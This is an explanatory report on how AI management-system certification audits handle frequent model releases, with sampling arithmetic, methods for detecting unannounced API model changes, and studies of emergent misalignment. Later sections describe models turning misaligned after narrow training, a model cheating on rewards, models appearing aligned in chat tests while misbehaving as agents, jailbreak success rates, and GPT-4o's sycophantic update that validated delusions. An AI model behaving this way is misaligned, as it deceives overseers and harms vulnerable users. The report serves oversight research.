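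The certification body must suspend the certificate if, for example, the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or the client refuses audits at the required frequency. One bad update wouldn't normally be enough, because the auditors would have to show that the management system had seriously failed. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, in most cases for no more than six months. If the client doesn't fix the problem by the certification body's deadline, the body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. With a reduced scope, Calder could, for instance, lose certification for its assistant but keep it for a programming tool.

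Even then, Calder could keep serving the February version to its users, because the certification body has power over the certificate and neither standard extends that power to the model.

The certification body can also change its audit programme, which is its plan for the whole cycle, because one surveillance audit per calendar year is a minimum. When it sets or adjusts the programme, it must consider the client's size, the complexity of its management system, products and processes, how effective the system has proved, and the results of earlier audits. It may also consider complaints, performance data and the concerns of interested parties. Neither list includes the number of releases, although it would fit under the complexity of products and processes. At the end of every audit, the team must confirm that the programme is still appropriate or identify changes to it, including to the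 frequency of surveillance. Calder's auditors could therefore decide in January 2027 that a company that updates its models weekly needs quarterly visits.

The certification body can't change the length of the cycle on its own. A note to clause 9.1.3.2 allows a cycle other than three years if an industry-specific certification scheme specifies one. A scheme for frontier developers could use this to require a full audit every year, though the note would also allow a longer cycle. Yearly full audits would be more thorough than surveillance audits, but an update shipped in the week after one would still come almost a year before the next. A scheme would do more to address that gap by specifying which model changes developers must report and which lead to a short-notice audit.

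### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 seems to leave most of these rules unchanged. NABCB's checklist shows AI-specific additions beside the general clauses, but none for the notice duty, special audits or suspension. The standard's contents list, ISO/IEC (2025), does have headings for special audits and suspension, but where the standard has nothing to add, as on the structure of certification bodies, it applies the corresponding clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1. An AI developer therefore probably has the same duty to report changes as a certified company outside AI.

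The additions mainly concern surveillance. The duty to fit the surveillance programme to the client's AI risks is the best basis in either standard for insisting that a frontier developer needs more than one audit a year. But the standard refers to "risks and effects to the client". Read literally, that covers harm to a patient who takes a double dose only if it exposes Calder to lawsuits or bad publicity. A broader reading makes more sense because ISO/IEC 42001 requires developers to consider the consequences for individuals and societies, but a certification body could use the literal reading to defend a minimal surveillance programme.

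ISO/IEC 42006 also widens what goes into the surveillance report. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, audit reports have to include significant changes only if they affect the management system. ISO/IEC 42006 drops that condition, which makes it easier to argue that the report should include a new flagship model even if the developer's procedures stayed the same. But ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't define "significant" either, and the report comes months after many of the changes it lists, too late to prevent harm from them.

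Another added rule covers confidential records, such as source code, that a client may withhold from auditors. If the certification body decides it can't audit the system adequately without them, it must tell the client that the certification audit cannot take place until access is arranged. The two sides must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets.

A developer might become more secretive about a model it trains a year after the certification audit, but the rule doesn't expressly require the certification body to ask again what the developer is withholding. The certification body probably should ask, since its surveillance procedures have to be consistent with those for the certification audit. Asking again matters most in a short-notice audit of a new release, because developers are likely to guard their newest models most closely.

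### What outsiders can find out

The public learns very little of this. Certification bodies must publish their general processes, including how they suspend certificates and handle complaints. A customer who asks about Calder's certificate would normally learn if it had been suspended, but usually not why. In exceptional cases, for example for security reasons, a client can have the certification body restrict access even to the basic facts about its certificate.

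The certification body must keep confidential any notices of changes, answers to enquiries and reports of short-notice audits, as well as what complainants and regulators tell it about a client.

When someone complains about a certified developer, the certification body should acknowledge the complaint and report its progress and result to the complainant whenever possible. The certification body decides with the complainant and the developer whether to make the subject and outcome public, so the developer has a say in whether outsiders hear about its own failure.

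Developers can publish more themselves, because the confidentiality rules bind the certification body. Calder could list every change it reported and every short-notice audit that followed. If it did not, outsiders would mostly depend on legal powers to see the certification body's records. The certification body must keep those records for the current cycle and one more, so the file on Calder's first cycle should exist until about the middle of 2032.

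### Whether a revision will change these rules

ISO periodically reviews its standards and decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw them. ISO/IEC last confirmed ISO/IEC 17021-1 in September 2020. UKAS, the British accreditation body, welcomed that decision because a full revision can require certification bodies to retrain auditors and update their systems on a strict timetable.

The next review closed on 5 March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC (2015), the current edition. The entry gives no result and names no successor. The Japanese Standards Association's *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), from July, gives updates from the ISO committee responsible for the standard. They cover standards including those for inspection bodies and for bodies that certify people or products, but not ISO/IEC 17021-1. The review could still lead to a revision, but none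 seems to be far along.

A new edition wouldn't automatically apply to AI certificates, because ISO/IEC 42006 cites the 2015 edition by date, and a dated reference covers only the edition cited. ISO and IEC would also have to update ISO/IEC 42006 before a stricter notice duty formally became part of it.

A different standard, ISO/IEC 42007, may matter more for model changes. JSA reports that ISO and IEC are developing it as a framework for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Because AI systems keep learning and changing, the framework is meant to combine product certification with other kinds, such as management system certification. Such a scheme could test a particular model as well as the company's procedures, and specify what happens to the certificate when the developer replaces that model.

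## How many releases fall between two audits

Calder's dates are invented. For a real developer, the number of releases between audits depends on its certification date, what the certificate covers and how often it releases models. Companies publish some of this information, but rarely all of it.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

The big cloud companies were certified early. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024 (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*), and Google Cloud announced its own on 18 December (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Its certification body was Schellman, the employer of Tamura and Sigman, who describe what surveillance audits sample.

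Schellman also certified Amazon, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, and audited IBM for its Granite language models. Microsoft used a different body, Mastermind, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software (Microsoft, 2025). It also used Mastermind for a certificate covering the models it offers through its Azure cloud, according to an undated Microsoft post.

| Developer | Certification body | Announced | Scope as the developer describes it |
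|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Schellman | November 2024 | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | Not named | December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and Gemini (App) |
| Anthropic | Schellman | January 2025 | "our AI management system" |
| Microsoft | Mastermind | By March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Microsoft | Mastermind | No date given | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
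| IBM | Schellman | No date given | "our flagship Granite models" |
| OpenAI | Not named | No date given | Consumer and business products and models, as AI producer and AI provider |

None of these descriptions includes a model version, which fits the certification rules. Most list products or services. Google's ISO/IEC 42001 page, for example, lists the Gemini app but does not specify whether the scope covers training the models behind it. IBM's wording is also loose and makes the certificate sound like one for the models themselves.

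Anthropic's announcement doesn't say which products its management system covers. A help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among Anthropic's credentials and sends readers elsewhere for consumer products. That might mean the consumer app is out of scope, or only that commercial customers are the ones who ask about certificates. The certificate, which Anthropic says is on its Trust Center, should show which products are covered.

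OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 status is harder to establish. Its *Security & privacy* page describes an ISO/IEC 42001 management system and shows a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified", but gives no certification body or date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which enterprise products fall under each of three audit frameworks, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications but not ISO/IEC 42001.

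The table's focus on products probably doesn't explain why ISO/IEC 42001 is missing, because the table includes ISO/IEC 27001, which also certifies a management system. OpenAI may have obtained the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after July, or its pages may be inconsistent. Either way, it claims the certificate without giving the date, which an outsider would need to work out its audit calendar.

Some developers mention the standard without claiming a certificate. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) "references" ISO/IEC 42001 along with other guidance, which requires no audit. The compliance answer in xAI's *Security* FAQ names only one audit standard, SOC 2 Type 2, an American report on security controls. The French developer Mistral lists SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy in *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification*. Neither answer rules out an ISO/IEC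 42001 certificate, but a company that had one would probably mention it there.

### Anthropic's launches beside its audit calendar

Amazon says AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025, a year after announcing its certificate. Patil reports no findings and doesn't say which services or model changes the auditors sampled.

Outsiders have to infer Anthropic's audit dates from the timing rules. Counting from the announcement, the first surveillance audit was due by 13 January 2026 and the second is due by 13 January 2027. The certification decision must have come at least slightly before the announcement, so the true deadlines are a little earlier. If Schellman held the first audit during 2025, the calendar-year rule also brings the second deadline forward to 31 December 2026.

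*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry security body, shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry "created or renewed" on 21 October 2025. The registry also gives that day as the date it first listed Anthropic, so the entry was most likely new and the date is probably not that of an audit.

The launch dates come mostly from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) for developers. Among Claude models, Haiku models are small and cheap, Sonnet models cost less than Opus models, and Fable and Mythos are the most capable. Fable is open to general users, while Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations it has verified. The table lists launches from late September 2025 onwards.

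| Date | Launch | Audit event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | | Certificate announced (published) |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | |
| 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | |
| 21 October 2025 | | Registry entry (published, probably not an audit) |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | |
| 13 January 2026 | | Latest date for first surveillance audit (inferred) |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | |
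| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | |
| 13 January 2027 | | Latest date for second surveillance audit (inferred) |
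| 13 January 2028 | | Certificate expires (inferred) |

In the twelve months to 9 November 2026, Anthropic released 17 named models in 14 launches. The intervals between launches averaged 27 days and ranged from six to 73. These counts are a minimum, because the app's release notes leave out Mythos Preview, whose date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

Thirteen of those launches came after the inferred deadline for the first surveillance audit. If Schellman instead held that audit around the date of the registry entry and the next one a year later, 13 launches would also fall between the two, but the set would be slightly different.

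By 9 November, nine of Anthropic's 13 launches since January had a newer version in the same line. Each Opus model from 4.5 to 5 was the newest Opus for 42 to 73 days, with an average of 60. An auditor who asked about Opus 4.6 in January 2027 would be asking about a model with four newer versions. Customers may still be using it, since Anthropic keeps older models available for a while. Sonnet 4.5, for example, launched in September 2025 and retires from the API on 30 November 2026, fourteen months later.

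A launch by Anthropic can also fall within other companies' audit calendars. All four launches between 22 September and 9 November 2026 were available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon's certification covers Bedrock, so all four reached a certified Amazon service after Amazon's November 2025 surveillance audit. Google's certification covers its cloud platform, and Microsoft's covers Azure AI Foundry Models, though Microsoft's post names only OpenAI's models as an example.

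This gives several auditors a reason to ask about the same model, but they would ask different questions. Amazon's auditors can check how Amazon decides to offer a model and what it tells its customers. They probably can't see how Anthropic trained the model or which tests it failed during development, so their audits don't lead to an earlier examination of Anthropic's own decisions.

### How long a change waits

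The wait is the time from the day a change goes live to the next outside audit. If Schellman audited on 13 January 2027, the average wait for the 13 launches after January 2026 would be 197 days, and the longest would be 342 days, for Opus 4.6. If audits took place every 21 October, the average would fall to 140 days, because Anthropic launched several models in September and early October, only weeks before the audit. The longest wait would still be 331 days, for Opus 4.5.

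If launches were spread evenly, the average wait would be half the time between audits.

| Time between audits | Average wait | Longest wait | Launches in between at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (LRQA's usual visits) | 3 months | 6 months | 7 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 14 |
| 17 months (Calder) | 8.5 months | 17 months | about 20 |
| Almost 24 months (the limit) | 12 months | 24 months | 28 |

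The limit comes from the calendar-year rule. A certificate dated 30 December 2026 could have surveillance audits on 2 January 2027 and 29 December 2028, which fall in the right calendar years and in the certificate's first and second years. But it would make little sense to pay for a surveillance audit three days after certification, so a gap like Calder's is a better guide to how long the wait could get in practice.

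These figures assume that no reported change or complaint brings the auditors in early, and that they look at every change when they arrive. With so many changes, auditors usually won't look at them all.

### The chance that an auditor picks a given change

Suppose a developer made 12 changes since the last audit and the auditor picks three at random to examine in detail. Each change then has a 25% chance of being examined. If the developer skipped its risk assessment for two of the 12, the auditor has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the two. If it skipped the assessment for all 12, the auditor is certain to find skipped assessments.

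The last case is the best argument for sampling. An audit is meant to test the process, and if the process always fails, any three records will reveal the failure. A sample of three is much less likely to include the single launch where staff were short of time and skipped a step.

An auditor who instead always picked the three biggest launches would find every problem with a flagship but never look at a small update. A change the auditor skips will probably not come up again before recertification, when there could be some 40 launches to choose from.

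Sampling more changes at each visit raises the chance that any one of them is examined, while visiting more often shortens the wait. If the auditor examined six of the 12 changes in one yearly visit, each would have a 50% chance of selection and wait six months on average. With two visits a year and three of six changes examined each time, the chance would still be 50%, but the average wait would fall to three months. A developer whose models stay newest for two months benefits more from an extra visit than from a larger sample, because more of what the auditors examine will still be current.

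All of this depends on how many entries are in the log. Over the 49 days from 22 September to 9 November 2026, the Claude Platform notes have entries on 24 dates, and only four of these announce a new model. Most of the others concern billing, administration and programming tools. If a developer's internal log mixed launches with entries like these and had 60 entries a year, a random sample of three would give each entry a 5% chance of being picked. To find risky changes, an auditor would have to sort the log first, which requires knowing which kinds of change matter.

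### What a count of releases leaves out

A count of launches measures pace but is a poor measure of risk. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic calls a faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5, counts the same as Fable 5, the first general release of a more capable class of model. The count also leaves out changes in access. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them and restored it on 1 July 2026. Whatever the reason, the suspension and restoration probably mattered more to an auditor than most of the launches in the table.

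The count also leaves out changes without a new model name, even when the developer announces them. On 7 July 2026, Anthropic let Claude draft, send and organise email through its Microsoft 365 connector with an administrator's permission, which brings the mailbox risks described earlier. Other changes reduce risk. On 7 October, Anthropic limited the web pages that some of its agents can fetch, to make it harder for them to leak data. On 3 November, it reported in its notes that text from three models already in service, including Opus 4.7, now carries a watermark. A count like this one can't include updates that developers don't announce.

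Frequent releases do not show that a process is failing. A developer that launches a model every month gets a lot of practice at assessing models, and its staff may do it better than a team that does it once a year. Small changes between versions are also easier to test than large ones, since the developer has recent results to compare with. If Anthropic had combined its improvements into one launch a year, the auditors would have had one large change to examine, but users would not obviously have been safer.

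Developers can also check themselves more often than auditors check them. Anthropic says that it tests new models before release, publishes a detailed document with each new model family and issues Risk Reports every three to six months. It makes these reports subject to independent outside review. If they appear on schedule, two to four fall between yearly audits, and each covers threats and safeguards that a surveillance auditor might not have time to examine. The reports are not part of the ISO/IEC 42001 audit, although an auditor could ask to see them as evidence that the developer reviews its risks between visits.

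## Experiments that detect unannounced model changes

An auditor who samples a developer's change log will miss any change that nobody logged. Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes by asking a model the same questions at different times and checking whether its answers differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers have cut the cost of hourly checks from hundreds of dollars a year per model to less than one dollar. Other experiments have tested how much a small change to a model can affect its behaviour.

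### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. They gave each version the same questions on eight tasks, with the setting for randomness close to zero. Some of the shifts were very large:

| Measure (%) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
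|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Answered them when the prompt included a jailbreak | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Wrote working code, after removal of extra text | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The sensitive questions were 100 requests that a model should not answer directly.

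Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. On an opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than randomness would explain.

Many readers took the results to mean that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that its behaviour had changed but its capability had not. Capability is what a model can do, and it comes mostly from the long and expensive first phase of training. Behaviour is what the model does with a particular prompt, and developers change it regularly with cheap further training. For example, the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the code didn't run as delivered, although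 more of it worked once the marks were removed.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first edition of Chen and colleagues' paper tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so neither version was really checking. The later edition, which has 500 numbers of each kind, still shows a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including even numbers, which a model can easily rule out.

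The objection is a good response to headlines about ChatGPT getting stupider. Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving. The objection matters less for safety, because a person who asks for something dangerous gets the model's actual response, whatever its capabilities are. Judged by its responses, GPT-4 became safer. GPT-3.5 may have become slightly less safe without a jailbreak, though the increase from two to eight answers could be partly chance.

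OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side as dated snapshots, so Chen and colleagues measured how much could change for a customer whose alias moved from one snapshot to the next. They did not observe a silent update to a model under a fixed name.

### Testing whether an interface serves the model it names

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether companies that host Meta's Llama models really serve them as published. Meta releases the weights, so a tester can run a reference copy. A hosting company may lower the numerical precision, add a watermark or train the model further without telling customers. The test works like this:

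1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference copy, and ten from the company's API (the interface through which other software calls the model).
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Average these counts for pairs of reference answers, for pairs of company answers and for mixed pairs. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
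5. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles, repeat step 4, and do this many times to see how large a result chance alone produces.

If the company serves the reference model, mixed pairs should be as alike as any others. If all three averages are 6 matching positions, the result is 0. If the average for mixed pairs is 4 and the other two are still 6, the result is 4. The tester then concludes that the models differ if fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a result of 4 or more.

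The researchers first tried the test on copies of models that they had altered themselves, for instance by lowering the precision or adding a watermark. With ten answers per prompt, it caught the alterations in a median of 77.4% of trials, though it usually missed the smallest reduction in precision. Further training on computer code also changed a model's answers to Wikipedia prompts enough for the test to detect it.

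In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at nine companies, for a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one company). Eleven endpoints (35%) failed, meaning they did not match Meta's weights at either precision the researchers accepted as normal. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of the four on Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered from November 2024. Together AI, which co-author Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this link and say they shared no results with any provider before publication.

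A failed test gives an auditor reason to ask whether the company has a record that explains the difference. It does not show that the company did anything wrong or that its version was less safe. The size of the difference was only moderately related to how much worse or better a model did on a coding benchmark.

Outsiders have no reference copy of closed models such as GPT and Claude, but they can use answers collected earlier from the same API instead. The test then shows whether the model has changed since those answers were collected.

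### Tracking a model hour by hour

Running such a test every hour is expensive, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper one in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record these numbers. The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because of how the hardware groups requests. The method therefore compares averages over many requests, and shuffles the data to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance.

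One experiment tracked 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. It found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would change nearly once, on average, between yearly audits.

Of the 37 changes, however, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers found one change on xAI's 14 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot whose readings stayed level from June to December 2025. Frontier developers' own APIs may therefore be more stable than hosting companies' APIs, at least for models that return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

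The researchers could not confirm most of the changes. They asked four companies about changes they had suspected earlier. Two didn't reply, and two would not share details, though Nebius, one of the two that replied, said it made changes regularly. At least one detected change was probably trivial, because the token labels changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. With the randomness setting at zero, a model usually starts with the same word every time, but at a tie it sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then one of the words stops appearing.

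The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, so customers who hadn't read the changelog were using a different model without knowing it.

The two Chauvin papers also compare methods on open models that the researchers changed slightly. A score of 1 means a method always tells a changed model from an unchanged one, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices.

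| Method | What the API must return | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Equality test from Gao and colleagues | Answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied first words | The first word | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last score comes from a later trial with nine models and the others from a trial with five, so small differences between them mean little.

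Frontier models are harder to track than you would expect from these figures. The trial of tied words covered only cheap endpoints, and the method failed on two where the provider hid the model's reasoning, the text some models write before answering. Providers can also interfere with monitoring. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which rules out one-token checks of those models through OpenRouter. A dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and send stored replies, but it would risk its reputation if anyone noticed.

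Neither tracking method identifies what changed. A new graphics chip and a weaker safety filter might set off the same alarm. A change to a filter that acts only on dangerous questions might go undetected, because the prompt "x" wouldn't trigger the filter.

### When a change under one name affects safety

A tester has to measure harmful behaviour directly to learn whether a change affects risk. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* for the OpenAI alias gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI's documentation describes as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. A second model played a trusting user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

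Over 14 conversations of 20 turns each, the alias showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in mid-August 2025. By early October, the ratio had reversed. The sample is small, and the researchers took the August results from the makers of the benchmark they borrowed, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. But the GPT-4o alias scored about the same both times, so the setup is unlikely to explain the reversal.

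The update made the model safer, but an organisation relying on a risk assessment from August would still have had an inaccurate description of the model. The alias could also have been switched to a less safe version without notice.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, so tracking an API does not necessarily show how the model behaves for consumers. For example, it would not detect a change to the app's system prompt.

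### Narrow training with broad effects

Changes that look minor can affect behaviour unrelated to their purpose. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect called emergent misalignment, which they first reported in 2025. They trained models further on only 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The models then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The same code presented as teaching material had little effect.

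Later experiments have reproduced the effect, with varying strength. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced it in GPT-4o by training the model on insecure code, and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for developers who rely on staff to spot bad training data.

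In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code and, as a control, trained other copies on secure code using the same recipe. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Alignment scores fell after the insecure training in all four model families.

The effect can be weak. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after the insecure training, against 0.07% before. Even at the higher rate, a developer that asked such a model 100 questions would have only about an even chance of seeing a misaligned answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varied across questions,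 so a short test could easily miss the questions that reveal it.

These researchers deliberately trained on bad data, which a frontier developer would try hard to avoid, and none of the experiments measures how often ordinary updates have such effects. But some of the evidence involves data that a developer might well use. Kaplan describes work by Qi and colleagues in which harmless training data weakened a model's safety training, and work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding tasks and then became misaligned on six separate evaluations.

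Filtering the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 produce sequences of numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

### What this means for a "significant change" rule

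Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer decides which changes are significant enough to require a new risk assessment, and the experiments show how poorly staff can judge this before training. Training a model on six thousand coding examples would look like routine maintenance in most companies, and a reviewer who expected side effects would probably look for them in the code the model writes.

A rule that requires review of only "major" changes can therefore miss a harmful change even when everyone follows the rule honestly. A short safety test of every change would be safer, but it would take time and money, mostly for harmless updates, and a badly designed test would give false reassurance.

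Kaplan's work suggests how to design an experiment that detects unannounced model changes. He first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to learn how much difference chance produces. He then compares models before and after training, with several questions for each kind of behaviour. In his experiments on two small open models, this method detected shifts of a few percentage points. An early run that combined seven kinds of behaviour into one overall score showed no change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

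He also found that reasoning can hide a change. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before answering, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A company that later turns reasoning off to save money could expose a problem its safety tests had missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

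A standard list of chat questions can also miss problems that appear in other settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code mixed with other data, gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained something related to coding. According to Kaplan, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that extra safety training made their model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

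### What customers and auditors can do now

A customer can check an API for changes at a cost of a few dollars a year if the API returns log probabilities or has usable ties. The hospital with booking software could run such a check every hour. If the check raised an alarm, the hospital could put 200 of its own questions about appointments and medicines to the model again to judge whether patients are likely to notice a difference.

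An auditor could compare the dates of detected changes with the developer's change log. A change with no entry might come from a new chip or from an update that nobody assessed. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires this comparison, but a certification body may ask a client about an unlogged change at any time.

Developers are better placed to detect changes because they can read their own models' log probabilities even if their API doesn't return them. They can also check that the live model is the one they approved. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the live model and ranks it against about 100 from a reference copy. If the reference is the approved snapshot, a mismatch means users are getting something the risk assessment may not cover. An auditor could reasonably ask for the results.

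Changelogs make these experiments easier to interpret. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the dispute over GPT-4. Disclosure has improved since then, at least at some companies. For example, an equality test can detect watermarking, and Anthropic's November 2026 note about watermarks on models already in service would explain the resulting alarm. But a changelog contains only what the developer decides to list. Only two of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues examined in 2024 disclosed any technique that alters a model's answers.

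A customer who uses a dated snapshot instead of an alias can test the next version before moving to it. The provider can still change its filters or serving software, though, and people who use a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot. Snapshots also expire. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, compared with fourteen months for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. A retirement notice gives customers a deadline for testing the replacement, but outsiders can't test the old version after it is retired.

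Auditors have the same problem if they arrive after a developer has retired a version, unless it kept a copy. If Calder had kept a copy of its February 2027 version, the auditors could ask its staff to run the missing safety tests in June 2028.

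## Harmful changes between audits and who caught them

Chauvin and colleagues could usually tell that a model had changed, but not whether the change had harmed anyone. Harmful changes have mostly been discovered in other ways. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained at least one, and in September 2026 OpenAI also held back a release before it reached users.

### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable, April 2025

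On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a new version under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

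The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with people who set out to cause harm, and no release test measured sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who talked to it said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

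VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user complaints that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's staff spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, they had concluded that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

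OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, to test for sycophancy before release, and to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't proactively announced this one because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

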